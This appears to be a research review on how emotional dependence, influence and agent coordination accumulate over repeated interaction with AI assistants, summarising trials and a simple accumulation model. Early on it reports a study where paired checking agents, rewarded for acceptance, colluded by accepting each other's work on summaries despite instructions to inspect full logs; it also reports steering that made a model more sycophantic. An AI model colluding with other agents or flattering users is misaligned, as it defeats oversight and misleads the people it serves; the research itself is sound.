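# How dependence, influence and coordination build up in repeated interaction with AI systems, and what limits them

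## What builds up when the same parties keep interacting?

An assistant is an AI system that a person converses with, such as the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT or the companion product Replika. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, alone or alongside other agents. Both increasingly deal with the same parties repeatedly, and both can keep a memory, meaning any record of past interaction that the system can draw on later. Researchers study what accumulates over these interactions and what limits it. The answers could affect many people, since 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to US surveys cited by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Reliance to Overreliance*.

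*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a mathematical study without data, describes a person who consults the same assistant every day for a year, starting with driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. After a year, she follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. Her goals have not changed, and no single answer harmed her.

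*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work over many rounds. Each agent was told to accept the other's work only after seeing its complete log, which was always too long to send. Fresh agents refused, but after some rounds with a reward that favoured acceptance, pairs came to accept each other's work based on a summary. One such acceptance could be an isolated judgement, but repeated acceptances form a pattern that exists only across rounds.

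### Reliance, dependence, influence and coordination

Reliance is the use of an AI system's help, advice or company, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. People can rely on advice too little as well as too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts both rejecting a right recommendation and accepting a wrong one as failures.

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up, or that has displaced the person's own abilities or other sources of help. Studies use these terms differently, which makes their findings easy to misread. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which concerns software engineers, uses "dependence" for routinely working with a tool, which is often harmless. Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" as a neutral term and call the troubling form "overreliance", meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or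 exclusive, or that reduces autonomy.

Heavy use does not establish dependence. The criteria for classifying real conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) do not count exchanges of 30 to 100 messages or more on a complex task, consultation across many areas of life, or calling the assistant a friend as dependence, so long as the person functions independently and has other resources. Nor does a drop in performance when the tool is removed establish dependence. An accountant works more slowly without a spreadsheet, but that does not mean using one has harmed her. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) distinguish missing a useful resource from having been changed by using it.

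Influence is the effect of one party's outputs on what another believes, wants or does. Agents coordinate when their actions come to fit together, either by agreement or because they adapt to one another. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants but breaks a rule or goes against the interests of those they work for.

Any of these can be present while the others are absent or negligible. A programmer who has an assistant convert file formats relies on it, but it doesn't displace anything she needs or change her mind about anything. Someone else may be unable to sleep without a nightly conversation but hold the same opinions and make the same decisions as before, which is dependence with hardly any influence on belief. There is also experimental evidence of influence without dependence. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a trial by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised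 AI dialogue initially reduced misconceptions about psychology more than a textbook refutation or a neutral chat did. Two months later, participants who had the personalised dialogue still did better than the neutral group, though nothing suggests that they had come to need the assistant.

Coordination without influence is a borderline case. Cahyono cites work in which models of the same family more often make the same choice when they cannot communicate. Their similar training makes their actions match before either has influenced the other, so an observer who sees two agents coordinating cannot infer that interaction caused it.

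Dependence by definition begins as reliance, but it can continue after the reliance ends. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users could no longer rely on it, and some reported grief, anxiety and lost sleep.

### What carries the past forward

Earlier exchanges can affect the next one only if something preserves them. Within a conversation, the text so far does this, because a language model generates each reply from everything above it. In *Socioduality*, Çögenli (2026) describes the result as a chain in which each party's response becomes part of the conditions under which the other forms its next move. The final state does not reveal this chain, because two people can reach the same judgement when one verified the assistant's answer and the other accepted it without checking.

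Stored memory extends this across conversations. The system saves a full transcript, a summary or a list of facts about the user, and feeds it into a later session. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) think that memory across sessions, together with personalisation, probably makes an assistant seem more real to its user. For agents, stored memory can be nearly all that persists between rounds.

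Past interactions also leave the person with habits, skills and beliefs that software settings cannot directly change. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats trust as something a user learns and revises over many interactions, both by noticing when the tool succeeds and by watching colleagues accept its answers unchecked. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that a designer can usually reset the arrangement between person and AI faster than its effects can be reversed. Removing an AI suggestion from the screen does not remove its influence on someone who has already anchored on it, and restricting delegation does not immediately restore a lost skill.

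The slowest buildup happens through training. Developers collect users' ratings and preferences and train later versions of the model on them, so what pleased many past users shapes how the model responds to a new user from the first day. Deleting every stored memory does not undo this. Mitchell and colleagues object that current reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for people's immediate preferences, not for how those preferences change over a long period. If users like a reply that also makes them a little more dependent, the training signal records only that they liked it.

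### Why tests of single replies miss accumulation

Most safety evaluations of language models score one reply at a time, based on whether the model refuses a harmful request or whether its answer would help someone do damage. This works when a single reply contains the whole risk, but it can miss harm that builds up over many replies. One supportive reply to a lonely person may be appropriate, but a hundred replies that each encourage a small withdrawal from other people could leave that person isolated, even if none of them looks worse than the first.

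Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so an evaluator who read one turn at random would usually see no sign of it. These figures show that signs of overreliance are scattered through a conversation. They are much weaker evidence about growth over months, because among the 63 people whose records had usable timestamps, the median history spanned only two sessions and about a tenth of a day.

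The same messages can mean different things depending on how they are spread over time. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one chat, but across ten weekly sessions it may indicate a serious and persistent problem, even though the amount of text is about the same.

Oberman's argument goes further because it concerns what any message-by-message check could find in principle. He argues that the freedom to ignore advice, which is commonly thought to make advice safe, is a property of a single exchange, and that the share of advice a person follows can gradually change over a relationship. In his model, a message can deepen reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway. Reliance can therefore grow over many such messages while a check on how far each one moves the person's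 behaviour registers zero every time.

Long-run evaluation therefore has to follow the relationship and include a comparison. People change over six months whether or not they talk to an assistant, so a before-and-after measurement can't isolate the assistant's effect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues ask for a comparison with another history of interaction, followed over the same period. Such studies are expensive, and participants drop out. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) notes that the vast majority of research on how relations between people and AI systems develop still uses single sessions, and the longer controlled trials typically last weeks.

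What the evaluator counts also matters. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as behavior, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes a behavioral measure for emotional support, which is how often a person who has feelings to manage takes them to the AI rather than managing them alone or with other people. An evaluator could not detect a rise from two occasions in ten to eight in ten by reading any single reply. Evaluators would still need to consider the person's abilities and access to human support, since the share measures only reliance.

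### A simple model of accumulation

One line of arithmetic is enough to show how small additions become large or stay small. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

x(t+1) = (1 − d) · x(t) + g

Here x(t) is the amount of whatever has built up after t sessions, such as the habit of asking the assistant before thinking. Each session adds g, and a share d of the existing amount fades between one session and the next. Starting from zero, the amount after t sessions is (g/d) · (1 − (1 − d)^t). It levels off at g/d, the point at which as much fades as each session adds. With g = 1 and two values of d:

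| Sessions | d = 0.10 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 43.4 |
| Long run | 10 | 50 |

The two cases are identical after one session, and after five the difference is still too small for a noisy questionnaire to detect, but in the long run they differ fivefold. A short trial can therefore give a good estimate of g but almost no information about d, even though the eventual level depends equally on both.

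Economists have long used this form. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) modeled present consumption as depending on a stock of past consumption that decays at a constant rate. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, applied a closely related equation to smartphone apps. They paid a randomly chosen quarter of about 2,000 American adults to cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payment lasted. The effect outlasted the payment but faded, with use 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payment ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The participants were volunteers using social media early in the pandemic, and their results don't give a value of d for conversation with an assistant.

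In Oberman's version, which is closer to the subject, x is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. This fraction cannot exceed one, so each message can only affect behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. If each message shifts a tenth of that remaining behaviour, reliance settles at 50% when a tenth of existing reliance fades per round, and at 83% when a fiftieth fades.

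### Four places where a limit can act

The equation has few parts, and a limit has to act on one of them.

It can make each session add less. Halving g halves x at every point. With d = 0.02, x is then 8.3 after 20 sessions and 25 in the long run. For an assistant, this mostly means changing its manner. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) lists possible changes, such as keeping a calm tone, being brief, avoiding endearments and periodically directing the user towards other people.

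An intervention can increase d, the rate of fading. Breaks, unaided practice and time with friends would all do this, if they work. Doubling d from 0.02 to 0.04 has the same long-run effect as halving g, but the effect takes longer to appear. After 20 sessions x is still about 14, compared with 16.6 without the change, so a trial that ended then would underestimate the long-run effect.

Resetting the state x to zero every 20 sessions keeps it from passing 16.6. But a memory wipe clears only what the machine holds. If half of x is in the person's habits and each reset removes only the other half, the peaks climb to about 25. Similarly, in Oberman's account, a reset restores the person's earlier level of deference but not abilities that have decayed through disuse.

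It can instead remove whatever keeps g above zero, perhaps a training signal that rewards whatever users like at the moment, or a rule that agents cannot obey. This removes the pressure that a limit on g would have to withstand in every session. In the model, removing the cause sets g to zero, but what has already built up must still fade. It halves about every 34 sessions at d = 0.02 and about every seven at d = 0.10.

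The equation applies whether or not x is harmful. Shared shorthand, earned trust and useful conventions (ways of acting that persist because each party expects the others to follow them) build up in the same way, and all of the limits except perhaps the last also reduce them. Oberman concedes that his own safeguards have this effect, since resets also erase beneficial memory and continuity.

### When the state no longer fades

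In the model above, the starting point eventually stops mattering. With d = 0.10, x after 20 sessions is 8.8 if it starts at zero and 12.4 if it starts at 30, and both values are approaching 10. The model does not describe lock-in, a state of an interaction that persists after whatever produced it has been removed, because x then no longer falls by itself.

A small change to the equation, in which fading stops once x passes 15, shows how abrupt this can be. With d = 0.10, the change has no effect because x never gets beyond 10. With d = 0.02, x passes 15 at the 18th session. It drifts back towards zero if the sessions end after the 17th, but stays at about 15.2 indefinitely if they end one session later.

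Several mathematical studies derive this behaviour from more careful assumptions. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a person's capacity to adapt can settle at either a high or a low level. If AI help substitutes for effort for long enough, this capacity falls below a threshold and does not recover when the help is withdrawn. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) lets reliance and skill change together and finds that small initial differences can lead to different long-run outcomes. Becker and Murphy had found the general reason decades earlier. When past use raises present use strongly enough, some steady levels of use become unstable, and a slight push leads either to a large rise or to abstention.

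These mathematical results show that lock-in follows from plausible-looking assumptions, but they don't measure how often real users or pairs of agents cross the threshold. They do imply that what a limit can achieve depends on which side of the threshold x is on. Below it, adding less to x or making it fade faster is enough. Above it, x stays where it is even after the sessions end, so someone has to bring it back down, either by deleting the record that holds it up or, if the person has lost their own skill, through protected practice and retraining.

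## Does daily conversation with an assistant make people emotionally dependent?

People who talk to an assistant every day differ from people who don't, often in ways that also affect loneliness, so comparing the two groups can't show what the conversations did. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to different kinds of assistant at random. In two large four-week trials, the kind of assistant made no detectable difference to loneliness or to contact with other people. Their results on attachment appear to conflict. One trial found no effect on emotional dependence, while the other found that people who had talked to a warmer assistant were sadder when the conversations ended.

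### Voice, text and topic

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people chat with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant one way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one kind of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). The nine resulting groups had about 109 people each and produced more than 300,000 messages in total.

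Questionnaires measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that causes problems in other parts of a person's life.

The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, even though the chatbot behaved differently between conditions and people behaved differently towards it.

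The revised paper finds no significant effect of either voice or topic, so two claims in older accounts of the trial should not carry much weight. In a summary matching the version that Fang and colleagues first released in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. OpenAI also linked voice modes to better well-being "when used briefly", a line quoted in Tech.co's *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*.

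The null result covers only differences between the groups, because every participant used ChatGPT daily. If a month of conversation had made everyone slightly more dependent regardless of voice or topic, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

The trial could also have missed modest differences between conditions. With about 327 people in each of the three voice or text conditions, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Adjusting for people's starting scores raises these chances somewhat.

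### The link with heavy use

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. OpenAI reported more negative effects among people who tended to get more attached in relationships, and among those who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life.

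These links do not show that heavy use caused harm, because researchers did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. She may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier at the end of the month, even if neither caused the other. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not help, because the break-up came later. OpenAI itself describes the links as correlational, not causal. They are still useful for deciding whom to study, since any serious harm is probably easier to find among the heaviest users than in an average across all users.

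OpenAI's companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use suggests the same. It applied automated classifiers to more than 3 million conversations and surveyed users. According to Tech.co, the vast majority of respondents did not engage emotionally with ChatGPT. An average over all users would therefore show little about the few who did.

### Whom people would rather talk to

The MIT and OpenAI trial also asked participants, at the start and end of the 28 days, whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed the answers in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among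 people assigned to non-personal topics.

Shi and colleagues think people often come across emotional support while doing something else. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to and gets a sympathetic reply. This goes better than expected, so the worker is more willing to raise a personal matter next time. The open-ended group's results fit this account, since its members could talk about anything and their preferences still moved towards AI. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that put emotional support at only about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, but that is still a very large number of exchanges out of billions.

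The result is more directly relevant to dependence than a loneliness score is, because dependence can mean replacing other sources of help. But participants may have changed their stated preference without changing whom they talked to, since conversation topic had no significant effect on how much they socialised in the same trial. Some may also have learned what the assistant could do. A person who has never discussed a worry with an AI will probably say she prefers humans, and a month of decent conversations gives her a reason to reconsider.

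Shi and colleagues call the shift "path dependence", meaning that early choices constrain later ones. The trial doesn't quite show this, because the researchers chose the first step for the participants and the published figures end too early to show whether the new preference affected later choices. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* is an argument for regulation, not a full statistical report, and it gives the percentages without significance tests.

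### Setting the strength of relationship-seeking

Voice and topic affect an assistant's manner only indirectly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly controlled relationship-seeking, behaviour by which an assistant presents itself as a social partner through warmth, self-disclosure and claims of feeling.

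They used a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the original activations and v for the vector, the next layer receives

h + λ · v

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it more formal and distant.

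Kirk and colleagues obtained v from nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply in which the assistant tried to befriend the user with one in which it kept its distance. They trained v so that adding it made the friendly reply more likely relative to the distant one, and subtracting it made the friendly reply less likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internals are open to researchers. The main trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

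The researchers used steering instead of a simpler written instruction to "be warm" because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models working from instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the text stayed coherent.

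The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, more often through general-purpose assistants than companion products. Participants talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned the strength of steering, whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the assistant had memory of earlier sessions. Of the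 1,996 who began these conversations, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between conditions. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### What a warmer assistant changed

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two positive strengths with the two negative ones, here called warm and cold assistants. After their first conversation, participants rated warm assistants 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

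People tiring of warmth explains only about half of this, because they got used to the cold assistants at least as much as they tired of the warm ones. Ratings of warm assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19. Over 19 sessions, that is a loss of about 3.2 points for warm assistants and a gain of about 3.6 for cold ones.

Two comparisons from the trial show how manner and topic differ in their effects. All figures are points on 100-point scales, either averaged over the month or measured at its end.

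| Outcome | Warm minus cold assistant | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
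| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The assistant's manner affected what people thought it was more than the topic did, but the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it. The difference in reliance between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of that difference comes from the questions, which asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. A debate about government policy gives people few occasions to do either.

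Warm assistants also raised what Kirk and colleagues call separation distress by 6.04 points. Once a week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Because participants were randomly assigned to assistants, this average difference is good evidence that an assistant's manner affects self-reported attachment.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

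Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the assistant less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An assistant that claims lived experience or shows too much emotion may put people off in a similar way.

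To see where real products fall on this curve, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year, and the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. That is below the strength that produced the most attachment, so making a typical 2025 model somewhat warmer would move it closer to that peak.

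The comparison is rough because it relies on single replies scored by one model, and it stops at 2025. It also can't separate warmth from the other differences between a steered Llama model and a commercial product. But it suggests that the trial's middle range covers assistants people actually use, and that λ = −1 is much colder than a typical assistant.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may enjoy each evening at the casino less than the last and still find it harder to stay away. Kirk and colleagues think something similar but milder happened in their trial, because the appeal of warm assistants faded while separation distress grew.

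Participants' feeling of being understood also declined by 1.7 points per week across all conditions, and faster with warm assistants. In a friendship, the early excitement usually fades too, but people come to feel better understood.

The evidence that participants came to want the assistant more over time is weaker than the evidence for the average difference. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points per week overall. It rose faster with warm assistants, but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The final week also drove the overall rise, and by then the same question was about losing the assistant permanently. Participants could have been sad that an enjoyable month was ending without having wanted the assistant more each week, and 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

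A behavioural test avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. 44% said goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. They reported separation distress of 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 among those who finished at once.

The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after one session. But participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long study or the single session. Although both groups came from the same recruitment pool, people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may have differed from the start.

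In the goodbye test, people said goodbye most often to moderately warm assistants, but the rate was also elevated at the coldest setting, so the average difference between warm and cold assistants was not significant. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. At λ = −1, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

People's intentions to seek AI companionship are better evidence of whether they want it. Participants who had talked to warm assistants were 5.8 points more inclined to seek it in future, after adjusting for their inclination at the start. A single session with a warm assistant had no significant effect on this inclination a month later.

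### How many people showed signs of dependence?

Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. For each participant they estimated one trend in liking, from the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the assistant was, and one in wanting, from the weekly separation distress. They sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
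| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This is a much weaker claim than a diagnosis, or than dependence in the usual sense. The main figures use only the direction of each trend, so the group includes people whose liking fell and whose sadness rose by a fraction of a point, though Kirk and colleagues also ran checks on the size of the trends. Each trend in wanting rests on at most four weekly answers, the last given as the study was ending, so ordinary variation in mood could easily reverse its direction.

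The 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell also can't serve as an estimate of how common dependence is. In the table, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by coincidence. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. It could therefore arise without any process that drives the two in opposite directions.

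Comparing the assigned groups is more informative, since random errors in sorting people should affect both groups about equally and would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Kirk and colleagues express the difference between groups as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It is one divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups.

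Roughly 25% of people who used a warm assistant were in the dependency group, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one. This difference of about 4.3 percentage points is equivalent to one additional person in the group for every 23 who used a warm assistant. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm assistant (about 27%) and those who discussed politics with a cold one (about 18%), equivalent to one additional person for every 11.

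The first of these estimates is very uncertain. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, gave p = 0.025, right at the edge of the usual 5% standard for a two-sided test. By a rough calculation from that value, the data are consistent with a number needed to harm of about 11, but also with almost no effect. The combined comparison is firmer (p = 0.002), with a plausible range of about 7 to 35.

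"Harm" is also a strong word for this outcome, because the calculation counts people whose liking and sadness moved in opposite directions and doesn't measure whether their lives got worse. The sorting uses the same ratings as the average trends, so the result partly restates them and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

### No benefit to mood or health that lasted

Growing attachment would be less troubling if it happened because the conversations were doing people good. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month, and combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

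Warm assistants had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks, whether good or bad. Warm assistants improved people's mood by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

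People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health by about 0.09 standard deviations, while the emotional ones had no effect. Kirk and colleagues call this missed benefit an opportunity cost. But the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised. The printed interval for the benefit of political conversations (0.08 to 0.25) also isn't centred on the estimate, so one of those numbers may be a misprint.

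Unlike the two trials, a two-week study of students described by PsyPost compared a chatbot with a person. One group texted daily with a randomly chosen student, and another with a chatbot instructed to act as a supportive friend. Students who texted another person became less lonely, while PsyPost reports that the chatbot failed to cure loneliness. If that result holds up in larger trials, how much people lose by spending time with an assistant depends heavily on whether they would otherwise have spent it with someone else.

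### Memory made little difference

Half of the participants in the month-long trial talked to an assistant with memory. After each conversation, another model, GPT-4o, summarised what the user had revealed and what the assistant had advised, and the assistant received these summaries in later sessions. The other half talked to an assistant that received no information from earlier conversations.

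People noticed when the AI had memory. They rated how much it seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no significant effect on how much they liked the assistant or on their emotional or social health, but it moved them 3 points towards seeing the assistant as a friend and raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' expectation that memory makes an assistant seem more real.

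Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant's warmth may make people feel remembered even when they aren't. Participants rated relationship-seeking assistants 13.2 points higher on personalisation even when the assistants had no memory. Alternatively, a month of short conversations may give an assistant too little to remember. The result is evidence that memory adds little to attachment in the first weeks, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect after a year of conversations.

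### Why the two trials seem to disagree

Fang and colleagues found no effect of assigned conditions on emotional dependence, but Kirk and colleagues found that warm assistants increased separation distress and the wish for AI companionship. The simplest explanation is that the trials varied different things. Everyone in the first trial talked to ChatGPT, and the conditions varied its voice and the subject of conversation. The second trial compared assistants that tried to befriend the user with assistants that kept their distance. Two versions of the same product could differ little or not at all, even with a six-point difference between those extremes.

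Sample size probably matters as well. The warm and cold groups had about 800 people each, compared with 327 in each voice or text condition of the MIT and OpenAI trial. If answers to the separation question had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, a 6-point difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, and the smaller trial would have had a fair chance of missing an effect that size.

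The trials also asked different questions. Agreeing that you are a little sad the week's conversations are over is a much weaker statement than saying you need a chatbot. People's answers could shift several points on the first question without changing on the second. On similar questions, the trials largely agree. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, personal conversations moved people towards discussing personal matters with an AI, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased the intention to seek AI companionship.

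Together, the trials make it fairly likely that a warmer manner and more personal topics increase attachment to an assistant within a month, by a few points on a 100-point scale. They don't establish that this attachment amounts to dependence, meaning reliance that has become hard to give up. Kirk and colleagues paid people to have short conversations on a fixed schedule, so their trial couldn't detect a growing habit from people coming back more often. Neither trial randomly assigned people to heavier or lighter daily use, so they can't explain why the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial did worst.

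## What happens over a year, and when the assistant is taken away?

The four-week trials ended too early to show whether attachment grows into dependence. Year-long studies allow more time, but researchers can't assign people to a year of heavy use, so these studies mostly record what people chose to do. But researchers can randomly choose people to lose access to their assistants. This also tests dependence more directly, because if an assistant has displaced contact with other people, that contact should recover after the assistant is removed.

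### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 439 of these users again about a year later. Both surveys covered well-being and three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they shared personal matters.

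Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher at the start were 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later, after adjusting for their other answers. They also used chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and disclosed more (0.28). But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

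The researchers then estimated a path from engagement through human contact to well-being. For companionship, the first step is −0.14, because people who used chatbots more for companionship spent less time with others in person. The second is 0.15, because people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the path through human contact, about −0.02 standard deviations. The other two kinds of engagement gave similar results:

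| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time in person | Link from time in person to well-being | Path through human contact | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the path through reduced human contact makes up about 30% of the total link of −0.07 between companionship and well-being. The remaining −0.05 is larger than that path, and it misses significance only because the estimate is less precise. These coefficients don't support the study's conclusion that reduced human contact mainly explains why engaged users had lower well-being.

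The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being. A move to a new city between the surveys, for example, could reduce human contact, lower well-being and increase chatbot use. As a check, Zhang and colleagues replaced use at follow-up with blends of earlier and later use. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. The result therefore depends mostly on how people were using chatbots when they reported their well-being.

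### What a 37.1% return rate leaves open

Only 37.1% of the original participants answered the second survey, mainly because 59.5% had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and could no longer be reached. About nine in ten of the roughly 480 people who remained took part.

Those who returned still differed from those who didn't. At the start, they had lower well-being, used chatbots less intensively and were more often single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't show a decline, because the first figure includes everyone who later dropped out.

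To adjust for this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which has two steps. The first estimates a score z for each person's likelihood of returning, using their first survey and the number of tasks they had completed successfully on Prolific. The second adds a new variable to each equation for well-being and human contact:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. λ is large for people who were unlikely to return, so the equations can account for how such people differ.

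This correction makes it unlikely that the results arose merely because the people who returned were less happy or lighter users to begin with. Correcting for unmeasured reasons for leaving is harder, because it requires a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to their social lives. The number of completed tasks is the best candidate here, but it is doubtful because people who do thousands of online tasks may spend more time alone at home. In the companionship model, λ was linked to time in person about as strongly (0.15) as companionship was. The correction therefore can't rule out that people left Prolific because their lives had become much better or worse after the first survey. It also can't show whether chatbot use reduced human contact or reduced human contact led to chatbot use.

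### Does motive or amount of use predict problems?

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) follows up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used an assistant for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey.

The five weeks of conversation had no detectable lasting effect on problematic use, dependence or loneliness. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

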